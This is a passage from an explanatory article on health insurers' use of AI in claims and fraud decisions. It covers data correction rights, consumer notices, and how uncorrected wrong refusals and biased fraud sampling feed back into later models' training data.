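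Humphreys also reports how health insurers handle data not covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that lets people dispute errors in credit and similar reports. For claims adjudication, 36% of companies tell consumers how they collect and use such data, and 42% let consumers correct it. For prior authorization, 44% allow corrections. Yet 63% say they have adopted practices for claims adjudication that include notifying consumers and letting them appeal over inaccurate data. The questions differ, so the figures needn't match, but the gap suggests that some companies have adopted policies that claimants can't yet use.

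The 42% figure also doesn't show what happens after a correction. Suppose a clinic's billing error makes six weeks of physiotherapy look like three, so the insurer refuses the knee scan. Correcting the record helps the patient only if the insurer reconsiders the refusal. The correction also has to reach every other copy of the wrong figure, such as one in a vendor's database or a stored summary. Imsirovic raised a newer version of this problem, in which AI agents carry information from one task to the next. The insurer has to know what an agent's memory contains and whether staff can correct or delete it when a policyholder asks.

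A useful notice would state the fact that decided the claim, whether a model supplied or interpreted that fact, and the direct phone number of someone who can change the outcome. A notice that says only that AI was used somewhere in the process gives the patient nothing to check. After a bulk correction, the letter should explain the mistake and enclose the payment, without requiring owners to claim again.

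### When a model learns from its own decisions

Uncorrected errors can carry over into later models. Insurers train new models on past claims, and the record of each claim normally includes only the final decision. If nobody appealed a wrong refusal, it enters the training data as a correct decision.

In the example of 1,000 refusals, 270 are wrong and 93 are reversed on appeal, which leaves 907 refusals in the records. About 177 of these, or 20%, are mistakes. A model trained on these records will tend to refuse similar requests. A few more patients will then give up, and their mistaken refusals will enter the next set of training data.

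Ordinary testing won't reveal this, because the insurer usually tests the new model against the same records. A better model that approved the 177 requests would appear to have made 177 errors. The measures that health insurers described to Humphreys, such as precision and recall, compare a model's answers with recorded outcomes, so they can't be more reliable than those outcomes. Checks for model drift, the decline of a model's performance over time, may also miss the problem, because a model that keeps making the same mistakes shows no decline.

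Fraud models have a related problem, because insurers find fraud only where they look for it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The current model selects 200 claims for investigation in the first district and 50 in the second. If its scores are no better than chance, investigators will find about four frauds in the first and one in the second. A new model trained on those results would estimate that fraud is four times as likely in the first district, although the rate is the same in both.

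An insurer can limit how much a new model copies the old one by recording how each past decision was made. A refusal that a blind reviewer confirmed is good training data, but one that an examiner approved in a batch mostly repeats the old model's output. Claims that adjusters decided without a recommendation are also useful because the model did not directly influence them. For fraud, investigators can check a small random share of claims regardless of their score, although this will bother some honest people.
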